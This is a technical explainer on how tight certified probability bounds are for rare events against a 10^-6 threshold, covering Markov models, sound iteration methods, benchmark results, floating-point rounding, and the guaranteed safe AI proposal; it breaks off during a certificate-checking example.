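# How tight are certified probability bounds? Published benchmark results and the 10^-6 threshold

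## What a certified probability bound is and how its tightness is measured

A certified probability bound is an upper or lower limit on the probability of an event in a mathematical model, together with a proof that the limit holds. For example, if a tool certifies the interval from 0.02 to 0.03 for the event "the machine breaks down before the job ends", the probability of a breakdown in the model must lie between those two numbers. Simulating the model many times and counting the breakdowns gives a weaker, statistical guarantee, because the resulting limit holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99 per cent.

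Engineers use such calculations where failures are serious and depend partly on chance. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) mentions randomised internet protocols and the fault trees that the nuclear industry uses to assess safety. The proof always concerns the model, so "true probability" here means the exact value in the model, which may differ from how often the event happens in the world.

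Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so that interval is always a correct bound but gives no information. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Most published bounds fall between vacuous and exact, and how tight they need to be depends on the purpose. An interval from 0.02 to 0.03 is excellent for a weather-dependent delivery schedule. But if the probability of a catastrophic event must be below one in a million (10^-6), an upper bound of 0.03 is 30,000 times the limit.

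### Four kinds of model

A Markov chain is a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. For example, a machine working through a job might, at each step, finish with probability 0.01, fail with probability 2×10^-9, and otherwise keep working. People usually analyze such a model to find a reachability probability, which is the probability that it ever enters a given set of states, in this case the failed state. The machine stops working either by finishing or by failing, so its probability of failure is 2×10^-9 / (0.01 + 2×10^-9), which is very nearly 2×10^-7. A larger chain has a similar equation for each state, and software solves the equations together.

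A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain in which a controller or an adversary also chooses actions. An operator might run the machine fast or slow, or an attacker might choose when to cut its power. The model assigns no probabilities to these choices, so the failure probability depends on the strategy for making them. A safety proof usually bounds the failure probability under the worst strategy the model permits.

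A probabilistic program is ordinary code that can also draw random values and condition on observations, which means discarding the runs that disagree with the data. The posterior is the distribution of the program's variables after conditioning. The posterior probability of an event is the probability that the event and the observations occur together, divided by the probability of the observations. An upper bound on it therefore requires an upper bound on the numerator and a lower bound on the denominator. The bound on the numerator must also be smaller than the threshold for the posterior. If the observations have probability 10^-3, a posterior probability below 10^-6 requires a joint probability below 10^-9.

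In a continuous-state stochastic system, the state is a list of real numbers, such as positions, speeds or temperatures, and random noise affects how it changes. Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a water tower as an example in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. At each step, pumps add water and consumers draw an amount that varies at random. The tower must neither overflow nor fall below its firefighting reserve. Volumes between those limits form the safe set, and all others form the unsafe set. The verifier must bound the probability that the volume ever leaves the safe set. Abate and colleagues describe unsafe sets that a system rarely reaches, such as mid-air collisions and reactor meltdowns, as a particular challenge.

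### What the upper and lower bounds are for

An upper bound alone is enough to certify that a probability is below 10^-6. For example, a proof that the probability is at most 4×10^-7 is sufficient, even if its exact value is unknown.

The lower bound is useful when the upper bound is too high. Suppose a verifier returns an upper bound of 10^-3 on the probability of a collision. If the lower bound is 9×10^-4, the modelled system collides about once in a thousand runs, so the design is at fault and a tighter analysis won't help. If the lower bound is 0, the upper bound may reflect real risk or a loose analysis, so the engineer can't tell whether to change the design or run a longer computation. Methods that yield only an upper bound leave the same uncertainty whenever that bound is too high.

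Many authors report the complementary quantity, a lower bound on the probability that the system behaves well. A lower bound of 0.999 on the probability of staying safe is equivalent to an upper bound of 10^-3 on the probability of failing to, and meeting a 10^-6 requirement takes a lower bound of 0.999999. When a task combines safety with a goal, such as "reach the depot without hitting anything", the complement overstates the probability of a crash because it also includes runs in which the vehicle hits nothing but never arrives.

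### Absolute and relative width

The absolute width of a certified interval is the upper bound minus the lower bound. The relative width is that width divided by the probability being bounded. The choice of measure hardly matters for common events, but for rare events it often determines whether a bound counts as tight.

The machine in the earlier example has a true failure probability of 2×10^-7, so it meets a 10^-6 requirement. A tool that guarantees an absolute error of at most 10^-6 may return an upper bound as high as 1.2×10^-6, which is too high to show that the machine meets the requirement. A tool that guarantees a relative error of at most 10 per cent returns an upper bound of at most 2.2×10^-7, which is low enough. An absolute error of 10^-6 is tiny compared with a probability of 0.3, but it is five times the machine's true failure probability.

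| True probability | Certified interval | Absolute width | Relative width | Certifies "below 10^-6"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.305 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.01 | about 3% | No |
| 2×10^-7 | 2×10^-7 to 1.2×10^-6 | 10^-6 | 500% | No |
| 2×10^-7 | 0 to 9×10^-7 | 9×10^-7 | 450% | Yes |
| 2×10^-7 | 2×10^-7 to 2.2×10^-7 | 2×10^-8 | 10% | Yes |

The interval from 0 to 9×10^-7 is very loose in relative terms, but it is enough to show that the probability is below 10^-6, because only the upper bound has to be below the threshold. A small relative width is useful because it guarantees in advance that a system well below the threshold will pass. With a relative error of 10 per cent, any system whose true probability is below about 9×10^-7 passes. An absolute error of 10^-6 gives no such guarantee, even for a system that never fails.

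The true probability isn't known beforehand, so a tool can divide the width by the lower bound instead, provided that bound is above zero. The result is at least as large as the true relative width.

### How the horizon tightens the requirement

The horizon is the number of steps or length of time over which the event may occur. A probability stated without a horizon is ambiguous, because "below 10^-6 per step" and "below 10^-6 over the whole mission" can differ by many orders of magnitude.

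The conversion uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. To keep the failure probability of a 10,000-step run at or below 10^-6, it is enough to keep each step's failure probability at or below 10^-10, since 10,000 × 10^-10 = 10^-6. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in under seventeen minutes.

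Conversely, a proven bound of 10^-6 per step certifies only 10^-2 over the same run. The union bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, and it is nearly tight when they are independent and rare. It can be very pessimistic when failures cluster, for example when one bad sensor reading causes trouble at hundreds of consecutive steps, because the sum counts the same mishap many times. A method that analyses the whole run together can give a tighter bound. Abate and colleagues say that the error computed by one tool, SySCoRe, doesn't grow linearly with the horizon, so the tool can give meaningful bounds even for an unlimited horizon.

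### Two sources of width

Width can come from stopping a calculation early. Many tools solve a finite model by repeated approximation and stop when the gap between bounds falls below a set value, the iteration tolerance. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* describes an algorithm, interval iteration, that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the true probability for every state. Each pass recomputes both bounds from those at neighbouring states. The algorithm stops once the gap is below the tolerance at every state, so each bound is then within the tolerance of the true probability.

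On the example machine, the lower bound starts at 0, the upper bound starts at 1, and the gap between them shrinks by about one per cent a pass. With a tolerance of 10^-6, the algorithm stops after 1,375 passes at an upper bound of about 1.2×10^-6, the failing result given earlier. Another 22 passes would bring it under 10^-6. After 1,764 passes the gap is below 2×10^-8, a tenth of the true probability. The user can fix the problem here by setting a smaller tolerance, or a relative one, and waiting a little longer.

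The abstraction gap is harder to remove. It is the extra width that comes from replacing a continuous system with a finite one. To put the water tower into a finite model, software can divide the range of volumes into cells and treat each cell as one state. But the risk varies within a cell. The chance of an overflow at the next step might be 10^-9 from the low end and 10^-5 from the high end, and a finite model that is valid for the whole cell has to include that whole range. The result is an interval MDP, an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in intervals. Solving it with no iteration error still leaves the 10^-5 in the upper bound.

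Smaller cells narrow the range, but the more variables a model has, the more cells this adds. Abate and colleagues model the water network in three dimensions when it has two pumping stations and one elevated reservoir. Halving the cell width along every axis multiplies the number of cells by eight in three dimensions and by about a thousand in ten. If the interval stays wide after the user tightens the tolerance, the width probably comes from the abstraction rather than the tolerance.

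### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Tightness matters in AI safety because one prominent proposal relies on certified probability bounds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing an AI system can expose failures but can't establish how likely the undiscovered ones are. It proposes equipping safety-critical AI systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that the probability of harm in the world model stays below some limit. Under the proposal, collective deliberation would ideally determine how much risk is acceptable.

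They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is Level 1. Level 8 is a search that, after any finite time, comes with a formula for how much of the state space it has yet to cover. Level 9 is a certified upper bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. They think strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. They formally define a verifier as taking a policy (the rule by which the AI system acts) and a world model, and returning a set of values between 0 and 1. A certified interval is one such set, and so is the vacuous interval from 0 to 1. The scale ranks the kind of guarantee, so a Level 9 verifier can still return a bound too loose to use.

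Dalrymple and colleagues also calculate how errors in the world model compound over the horizon. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and someone has proved that the system meets its specification in the model. The system then meets it in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n, which is about 99 per cent when ε is 10^-6 and n is 10,000. So even if failure is provably impossible in the model, the system could still fail in reality about one per cent of the time. A 10^-6 guarantee over those steps would need a model that errs at most about once in 10^10 steps.

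The world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to this objection that a world model can include its own uncertainty, for instance by allowing a whole set of possible human behaviours, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a good argument that a bound can be correct, but a weaker one that it can be tight. Each behaviour the modeller adds to the set can raise the worst case, and a model that covers everything people might do could easily push the upper bound towards 1.

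The main programme on these lines has changed course since it began. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded it with £59 million under the name Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. In April 2025, nine teams were to develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). By November, ARIA had cancelled a separate strand on machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills by default. The strand's £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof.

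ARIA then turned the applications towards cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* page announces eight projects, worth £22 million, on proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The agency dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications (systems in which software steers physical processes), but the first-phase projects will continue to their scheduled end. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis that Ammann published as programme director in May 2026, still gives an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome as an example of a specification. ARIA's *Funded projects* list shows active theoretical work on stochastic verification at York and on supermartingale certificates at Birmingham. These certificates are functions whose expected value does not rise as a system runs, so they can be used to prove probability bounds. Proofs about software more often establish that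 a fault can't occur under stated assumptions than that it is rare, so the turn to cybersecurity may produce fewer public examples of certified failure probabilities than the original plan would have. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### Reading a published result

Anyone who wants to know whether a published bound would help with a 10^-6 requirement should look for five things.

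1. The event and its horizon. "Enters the unsafe set within 20 steps" is a much easier claim to bound than "ever enters it". Of the twelve benchmarks that Abate and colleagues tabulate, eight have a finite horizon and four an infinite one.

2. The size of the model. For a finite model the natural measure is the number of states, since the standard approach, as Andriushchenko and colleagues explain, works on a complete copy of the state space in memory. For a continuous system the number of variables matters more. In Abate and colleagues' benchmarks it runs from 1 to 50. The structure of the model matters too, so a success with 50 variables in one system doesn't carry over to 50 in another.

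3. The bound and its width. Both limits should appear, or at least the upper one, with enough digits. A table printed to four decimals can't show a bound of 10^-6, because its smallest nonzero entry is 0.0001, a hundred times too large. An entry of 0.0000 may conceal anything up to 5×10^-5 if the authors rounded to the nearest digit, and a safety probability of 1.0000 has the same defect. The underlying result may be far tighter than the table, but a reader can't certify anything from the printed figure.

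4. The runtime and the hardware. An hour on a laptop and an hour on a bank of graphics processors are different costs, and memory often runs out before time does. Some tools exchange one for the other. AMYTISS, which builds finite models of continuous systems, can recompute transition probabilities at every step instead of storing them, which saves memory and lengthens the run.

5. What the proof assumes. Badings (2025) points out that classical verification algorithms often rely on a precise mathematical model of the system, such as a Markov chain or an MDP. Other common assumptions concern the shape of the noise, the controller's access to exact measurements, and the accuracy of the computer's arithmetic. For the example machine, the whole result hangs on a failure rate of 2×10^-9 per step, which somebody had to estimate. If the real rate is 2×10^-8, the machine fails with probability 2×10^-6.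 The certificate of 2.2×10^-7 is then still a valid theorem about the model, and the machine itself misses the requirement by a factor of two.

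## Bounding event probabilities in finite models

In a Markov chain or MDP with finitely many states, the failure probabilities solve a system of equations, one for each state. Given enough time and memory, software can get as close to the solution as the user wants. But the standard algorithm, value iteration, gives no bound on its error, and its answer can be wrong by orders of magnitude. Researchers have developed several sound variants, whose stated error bounds always hold if the computer's arithmetic is accurate.

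### Value iteration and its stopping rule

Value iteration begins with an estimate of 1 at each failed state and 0 everywhere else. Each pass replaces the estimate at a state with the average of the estimates at its possible next states, weighted by the transition probabilities. In a worst-case analysis of an MDP, the software computes this average for every available action and keeps the largest. After k passes, the estimate at a state is the probability of failing within k steps. The estimates therefore rise towards the true values and never exceed them.

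The estimates may never reach the exact probabilities, so the software needs a stopping rule. It usually stops when a pass changes no estimate by more than a set tolerance. An absolute tolerance applies to the change itself, and a relative tolerance applies to the change divided by the new estimate. Neither test shows how far the estimates still are from the exact probabilities.

Consider a system with one undecided state. At each step it moves to "fail" with probability 10^-7, moves to "safe" with probability 10^-7, and otherwise stays where it is. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the true failure probability is 0.5. Each pass computes

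new estimate = 10^-7 + (1 − 2×10^-7) × old estimate.

Value iteration starts from 0, and its first pass gives 10^-7. This change is below the absolute tolerance of 10^-6, so the algorithm stops and returns a failure probability of 10^-7, although the system fails half the time. An engineer with a 10^-6 requirement would wrongly conclude that the system meets it by a factor of ten.

A relative tolerance of 10^-6 delays stopping but doesn't prevent the error. After k passes the estimate is 0.5 × (1 − (1 − 2×10^-7)^k). The iteration stops after about 912,000 passes, when the change per pass drops below a millionth of the estimate. The estimate is then 0.083, a sixth of the true value.

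Both answers are correct only as lower bounds. A smaller tolerance would help in this model, where the remaining error is always about five million times the latest change. To get within 10^-6 of the true probability, the user would have to set an absolute tolerance of 2×10^-13. In another model the ratio could be ten or ten billion, and the user doesn't know it in advance.

The error can occur even without tiny transition probabilities. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues describe a family of MDPs in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* in which every random choice is a fair coin flip. Two chains of n states lead away from the start, one towards the target and one away from it. At each state the controller can try to move forward, which succeeds half the time and otherwise sends the system back to the start, or it can jump to the end of a chain, with even odds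 of a good or bad ending. If the controller always moves forward, the estimate at the start first rises above 0 after n passes, and then only to 2^-n. For n = 20, the minimum probability of reaching the target is 1/3 and the maximum is 2/3. Two widely used tools, Storm and mcsta, both returned 0.247 for the minimum and 0.500 for the maximum when running value iteration at their default settings.

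### Interval iteration

Interval iteration, the two-sided method from the previous section, adds a second set of estimates that starts at 1 and falls. In the example with one undecided state, the gap between the two estimates after k passes is (1 − 2×10^-7)^k. After 912,000 passes, when the relative rule stopped value iteration, the interval still runs from 0.083 to 0.917. The gap falls to 10^-6 after about 69 million passes.

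More generally, if the system leaves the undecided state with probability e per step, narrowing the bounds to a width of w takes about ln(1/w)/e passes. Going from a width of 10^-6 to 10^-12 therefore only doubles the number of passes, to about 138 million, while making exits ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. For one state, 69 million passes are quick to run. But if a model with a million states converged this slowly, each bound would take about 7×10^13 state updates, or eight days at a hundred million updates a second.

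In an MDP, the undecided state might also have an action, "wait", that always leads back to it. The upper estimate at this state starts at 1. The software updates it to the highest estimate among the available actions, and the estimate for waiting is 1 because waiting leads back to the same state. The upper bound therefore stays at 1, although waiting never causes a failure. Loops in which a controller can keep the system indefinitely are called end components. Tools avoid the problem by merging each one into a single state before the calculation starts. Hartmanns and colleagues found several benchmark models on which a sound algorithm never finished without this step.

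### Sound value iteration

One of the sound variants is called sound value iteration. For each undecided state, it computes the probability x of having failed within k steps and the probability y of still being undecided after k steps. The failure probability from that state is x + ya, where a is a weighted average of the failure probabilities at the undecided states. In a Markov chain, every undecided state's failure probability therefore lies between the smallest and largest values of x/(1 − y) over the undecided states.

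In the example, after one step x is 10^-7 and y is 1 − 2×10^-7, so the ratio is 10^-7 / (2×10^-7) = 0.5. Because there is only one undecided state, the upper and lower bounds coincide and the calculation finishes after one pass. The method benefits from slow exits as long as the odds of failure when the system leaves are similar across the undecided states. If those odds differ widely, the smallest and largest ratios are far apart and the software needs more passes to bring them together.

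### Optimistic value iteration

Optimistic value iteration relies on ordinary value iteration often stopping close to the right answer. The software runs ordinary value iteration, adds a small margin to the estimates to get a candidate upper bound, and checks the candidate with one more pass. If that pass doesn't raise the candidate at any state, the candidate is a true upper bound. Estimates starting from 0 begin below it, and each pass preserves that order, so they can never exceed it. If the check fails, the software continues value iteration with a stricter tolerance and tries again.

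The check is useful for proving that a probability is below a threshold. At each step, the machine from the previous section finishes its job with probability 0.01 and fails with probability 2×10^-9. With 9×10^-7 as the candidate, one pass gives 2×10^-9 + 0.99 × 9×10^-7, which is about 8.93×10^-7. This is lower than the candidate, so one pass proves that the probability that the machine ever fails is below 10^-6. Interval iteration needed almost 1,400 passes. In a larger model, the candidate must have a suitable value for every state, including values near 1 at states close to failure, and value iteration supplies those values.

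On the slow example, optimistic value iteration saves little work. A candidate upper bound set 10^-6 above the lower estimate passes the check only if it is at least 0.5. The lower estimate must therefore first reach 0.499999, which takes about 66 million passes. The software does avoid updating a second set of estimates during those passes.

### Exact policy iteration

Policy iteration starts with a strategy that fixes one action at every state, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and solves that chain's equations. It then switches actions wherever that would improve the result, and repeats. There are finitely many such strategies and each round improves on the last, so the process ends with an optimal one. The exact version represents every number as a fraction of integers, so its final answer has zero width. The slow example has no choices, so solving its single equation once gives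 0.5.

Exact solutions matter because small errors can hide a better strategy. In a variant of an example by Hartmanns and colleagues, an attacker repeatedly chooses between two actions until the run ends. Action a causes a failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the run safely. Action b causes a failure with probability 10^-6, ends the run safely with probability 10^-6, and otherwise returns to the same choice. Always taking b causes a failure with probability 0.5. Suppose policy iteration starts with a and uses a solver accurate to 10^-6. The solver may report 0.100001 for a. Trying b once and then going back to a is worth 0.1000008, so b looks worse. The algorithm then stops and reports a worst-case failure probability of about 0.1 instead of 0.5.

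Exact arithmetic can produce very large fractions, which takes more time and memory. Linear programming, an alternative that solves all the equations and inequalities together with a general optimiser, has better theoretical guarantees on running time. In practice, the optimisers have their own tolerances. On the coin-flip family, the commercial solver Gurobi was correct only up to n = 18 with its default tolerance and up to n = 28 with its tightest.

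The table compares the methods on the example with one undecided state and a true failure probability of 0.5.

| Method | Work needed | Result | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, absolute tolerance 10^-6 | 1 pass | 10^-7 | Lower bound only |
| Value iteration, relative tolerance 10^-6 | 912,000 passes | 0.083 | Lower bound only |
| Interval iteration, width 10^-6 | 69 million passes | 0.5, to within 10^-6 | Both bounds |
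| Optimistic value iteration, width 10^-6 | At least 66 million passes | 0.5, to within 10^-6 | Both bounds |
| Sound value iteration | 1 pass | 0.5 | Both bounds |
| Exact policy iteration | 1 equation | 0.5 | Exact value |

### The tools and the early competitions

Most published results on finite models come from the tools PRISM, Storm and mcsta. PRISM is a widely used model checker with a graphical interface. Storm is written in C++ for speed and includes all the methods above. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) describes it as a decade-old tool that users can now run from Python and that also handles interval MDPs. The Modest Toolset's mcsta can keep parts of a model on disk.

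Developers test these tools on the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of models with properties to compute. Its maintainers gathered the models from many sources and translated each into the JANI language so that different tools can read the same problem.

The first QComp, a friendly competition between such tools, ran nine tools on 100 problems from this set in 2019. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) reports that each tool had 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory per problem, and that a result counted as correct if its relative error was at most 10^-3. Storm could accept 96 of the problems as input, mcsta 86, EPMC 63 and PRISM 58. On the 43 problems that all four accepted, Storm solved the most, though PRISM came very close when both used default settings.

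A relative criterion suits rare events, but the organisers checked results against reference values, so a tool could get full marks with plain value iteration. A correct answer in 2019 therefore shows that the tool was accurate on that problem, but not that it proved a bound.

Hensel and colleagues separated the two in a later experiment with the same limits, running Storm in several modes on 96 of the problems. The default mode often uses plain value iteration with a relative tolerance of 10^-6. The sound mode guarantees a relative error of at most 10^-3, apart from rounding, wherever a sound method is available. The automatic mode picks a configuration based on features of the model.

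| Outcome on 96 problems | Default | Sound | Exact | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved correctly | 73 | 73 | 43 | 84 |
| Wrong result | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Out of time | 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Out of memory | 16 | 18 | 27 | 7 |
| Not supported | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Requiring sound results barely reduced performance here, although the comparison slightly favors the sound mode because it had a looser tolerance to meet. Requiring exact results reduced performance a great deal. In every mode, more runs ran out of memory than out of time, so a longer time limit would have prevented only a few of the failures.

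QComp 2020 used the same problems but divided the evaluation into six tracks by the kind of correctness required. Hensel and colleagues say the requirements ranged from exact results to results that are only often within a given error ε. Storm was the only one of the nine participating tools with suitable algorithms for all six tracks.

The 2023 edition turned to harder problems, such as games between several players and controllers that can't observe the full state. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that six of its ten categories included experiments, including one on rare events with ten benchmark problems. Some rare-event tools don't produce the upper bound needed for a safety proof. For example, DFTRES simulates random runs of fault trees, which gives a statistical guarantee, and Ragtimer computes lower bounds for chemical reaction networks.

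### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Hartmanns and colleagues published the newest broad comparison in a journal in March 2026. They selected 80 problems, 50 from the benchmark set and the rest from grid worlds and models with end components. The task is to compute a probability in 35 of the problems and an expected cost or reward in the other 45. Each run had 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. They set a relative tolerance of 10^-6 for plain value iteration and required a proven relative error of 10^-6 from optimistic value iteration. They counted a result as wrong if its relative error exceeded 10^-3.

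Plain value iteration in Storm solved 74 problems correctly and gave 5 wrong answers, so the usual stopping rule failed on about one problem in sixteen, with errors at least a thousand times its tolerance. In mcsta, plain value iteration solved 72 and gave 7 wrong answers. Within the same limits, Storm's versions of interval and optimistic value iteration each solved 77, and none of its three sound variants gave a wrong answer.

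A proof that an algorithm is sound doesn't rule out bugs in its implementation. In mcsta, optimistic value iteration gave 2 wrong answers, interval iteration 12 and sound value iteration 13. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these at least partly to bugs in the code that merges end components.

Exact methods have become more practical. Exact policy iteration solved 27 of the 80 problems when it treated each model as a whole, and 50 when the software first split the model into groups of mutually reachable states and solved them one at a time, starting with those nearest the end. Giving it an initial strategy found by value iteration raised the number further. The exact version of value iteration solved 25, and linear programming with Gurobi solved 47.

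These results suggest that optimistic value iteration is a sensible default and that interval iteration in Storm is about as good. Earlier papers had found interval iteration clearly slower, but Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that this was due to weak implementations or the choice of test problems. Sound value iteration is faster than the other two on some problems and slower on others. It does best when the model spends a long time among states with similar probabilities of reaching the target. Plain value iteration is fine for a quick estimate, but its result can't be cited as an upper bound.

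Exact policy iteration is the better choice when a model has many transitions back to its initial state and isn't too large. Hartmanns and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 200 problems from a runtime monitor, a program that estimates the risk of letting a system continue from its sensor readings so far. The models in this set have many such transitions. Value iteration gave wrong results on many of the problems, and methods based on policy iteration or linear programming did clearly better. Since runtime monitoring is a safety application, good average performance on the general benchmark set is weak evidence that a method will work for a particular safety problem.

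### Very small probabilities

The benchmark comparisons report solved counts and runtimes, but the individual results are in archived logs. To find what a tool returned for a particular rare event, a reader has to check those logs or rerun the model. The bounded retransmission protocol, which Hensel and colleagues use to demonstrate how to run Storm, shows what can go wrong. It sends a file in chunks over an unreliable link and stops after a limited number of failed attempts.

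In a simplified version with 64 chunks, each attempt fails with probability 0.03, and the sender abandons the file after six failures on the same chunk. The probability of abandoning the file is about 64 × 0.03^6, or 4.7×10^-8. If each pass of value iteration covers one attempt, the first pass assigns 0.03 to the states with five failures, the second assigns 0.0009 to those with four, and the fourth assigns 8.1×10^-7 to those with two. With an absolute tolerance of 10^-6, the calculation stops after the fourth pass, when the estimate at the start of the file is still 0.

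A relative tolerance prevents this error because the software keeps iterating until the estimate has propagated back through all 64 chunks, and it ends close to 4.7×10^-8. Storm and mcsta also update estimates in place, starting with the states nearest the end, so they would do better on this model than the textbook version.

In the 2026 comparison, Hartmanns and colleagues didn't count a result as wrong if both it and the true value were below 10^-8. This is harmless for a requirement of 10^-6 over a whole mission, because either value would pass, but it matters for a limit per step. If that limit is 10^-10, as in the earlier example of a 10,000-step run, a tool could report 10^-12 for a true value of 9×10^-9, ninety times the limit, without being marked wrong.

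Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence about width in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. They extended Storm to produce both bounds and a certificate that a separate program can check, and required a relative width of at most 10^-6 at every state. Exact policy iteration or a modified interval iteration met this standard on 396 of 447 problems, within 15 minutes and 16 GB each. At a true probability of 4.7×10^-8, a relative width of 10^-6 is an absolute width of about 5×10^-14. Bounds that tight would show whether almost any probability is above or below a 10^-6 threshold.

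Model size limits this approach. Chatterjee and colleagues usually obtained their bounds within a minute for models of up to 10^5 states, but their computations usually timed out above 10^7. A model with ten variables, each taking five values, can have 9.8 million states.

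## Checking that rounding errors have not broken the bound

The soundness proofs for interval iteration and similar algorithms assume exact real numbers. Most software instead uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 in the standard 64-bit format. The processor rounds the result of every addition or multiplication to the nearest number that fits.

Rounding can make a bound false in a single step. Suppose a system fails with probability 1/3 and otherwise stops safely. The 64-bit floating-point number nearest to 1/3 is about 2×10^-17 too small. Interval iteration multiplies it by 1, the value at the failed state, and returns the product as its upper bound. This bound is below the true probability, even though the algorithm is sound in exact arithmetic.

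### When tiny errors matter

An error of 2×10^-17 is harmless unless a later step depends on it. *The Demand for Reliability in Probabilistic Verification* (Wimmer, Kortus and colleagues, 2008) describes a six-state Markov chain in which an even smaller error changes a later result. The chain reaches its target with probability 1/2 + 10^-18, where the extra 10^-18 comes from a path with three transitions of probability 10^-6 each. Neighbouring 64-bit numbers just above 1/2 are about 10^-16 apart, so the sum rounds to 1/2. When the model checkers PRISM and MRMC computed a second probability, which depended on whether the first was at most 1/2, both returned 1 instead of the correct answer, 0. A sound algorithm in the same arithmetic could have made the same mistake, because 64-bit numbers cannot distinguish 1/2 + 10^-18 from 1/2.

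Errors also accumulate, since each pass of value iteration can add a relative error of about 10^-16. If the system leaves its undecided states with probability e per step, the effect of an error lasts for about 1/e passes, so the total relative error can reach about 10^-16/e. In the previous section's slow example, where e is 2×10^-7, this total is only 5×10^-10. If e were 10^-12, it would be 10^-4, a hundred times the relative width of 10^-6 that users often request.

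Rounding errors matter more when the target probability is small. The format stores 10^-12 with as many significant digits as 0.3, but software loses precision when it adds a small number to a much larger one or subtracts it, for example when it computes the probability 1 − p of staying safe. If p is 10^-6, the stored value of 1 − p still determines p to about ten digits. At 10^-10, the per-step limit for a 10,000-step run, about six digits remain, and at 10^-15 only one. If p is below about 5×10^-17, the stored value is exactly 1, so the risk calculated from it is zero.

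Some software loses small numbers much earlier. PRISM can store a model as a decision diagram, a compressed graph in which equal numbers share a node. Wimmer and colleagues found that its diagram library, by default, treated numbers as equal if they differed by at most 10^-12. A failure transition with probability 5×10^-13 can therefore merge with 0 and drop out of the model.

Rounding errors will usually be far too small to change the verdict on a limit of 10^-6 over a whole mission. But ordinary output doesn't show whether a particular model is an exception, so a proof needs some way to control these errors.

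### Rounding in the safe direction

Processors that follow the IEEE 754 standard let a program choose which way to round. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, uses this to make fast model checking correct by rounding every result down when computing a lower bound and up when computing an upper bound. In the one-step example, rounding up replaces 1/3 with a number about 4×10^-17 above it, so the upper bound is true.

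This "safe rounding" works because probabilities are never negative. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) show in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that multiplying negative numbers can break a bound. For example, −2 is a lower bound on 1, but −2 times −2 is 4, which isn't a lower bound on 1 times 1. With non-negative numbers, adding, multiplying and choosing the smallest or largest result in each pass all preserve the direction of the bound. The software also has to round the model's transition probabilities both up and down, since a decimal such as 0.1 has no exact 64-bit form.

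Safe rounding can stop the bounds from converging. An upper estimate slightly above 1/2 stops falling once a pass would lower it by less than the spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers, because rounding up restores the old value. In the slow example, a pass lowers the estimate by e times the remaining error, so the estimate can get stuck about 10^-16/e above the truth. If e is 10^-11, the remaining error is about 10^-5, although the computation would probably run out of time first on a model that slow. The interval is still correct, and the user can see that it is too wide. If the bounds meet the tolerance, the rounding error must be smaller than the gap between them.

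On the six-state chain, safe rounding gives an interval from 1/2 to about 1/2 + 10^-16. A careful tool would then report "undecided" on whether the probability is at most 1/2. Wimmer and colleagues had proposed such three-way answers (true, false or undecided) as one of their remedies.

### Exact fractions

Exact fractions avoid rounding, but they can become extremely long. In the slow example, each pass of value iteration multiplies the denominator by five million. After the 69 million passes that interval iteration needs, the denominator would have about 460 million digits.

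Exact tools therefore usually solve the equations directly, as exact policy iteration does. The textbook method, Gaussian elimination, takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the number of states makes it take about eight times as long. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) found that this growth makes policy iteration practical only for small problems, while Storm's exact mode gave the same results and solved more instances.

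Views on how much time and memory calculating with fractions takes have changed. Wimmer and colleagues concluded from their own exact model checker that it took too much of both for large models. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) reported a method for MDPs that added little to the total model-checking time. Chatterjee and colleagues now describe exact policy iteration as efficient in practice, although it failed to solve many of their test models within their limits.

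### A certificate for an upper bound

A certificate lets a fast solver use any arithmetic, because a separate program then checks the answer with exact fractions. The check needs only one pass over the model, so the fractions stay short.

In this example, a pump is either normal or degraded until it finishes its job or fails. At each step, a normal pump finishes with probability 0.1, becomes degraded with probability 2×10^-5, and otherwise stays normal. A degraded pump fails with probability 0.001, returns to normal with probability 0.5, and otherwise stays degraded. The true probability that a normal pump ever fails is about 3.99×10^-7.

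Suppose a solver claims upper bounds of 5×10^-7 for the normal state and 0.002 for the degraded state. The values at "failed" and "finished" are 1 and 0. The checker applies the update from value iteration once to each of the other two states:

normal: 2×10^-5 × 0.002 + 0.89998 × 5×10^-7 ≈ 4.9×10^-7

degraded: 0.001 × 1 + 0.5 × 5×10^-7 + 0.499 × 0.002 = 0.00199825

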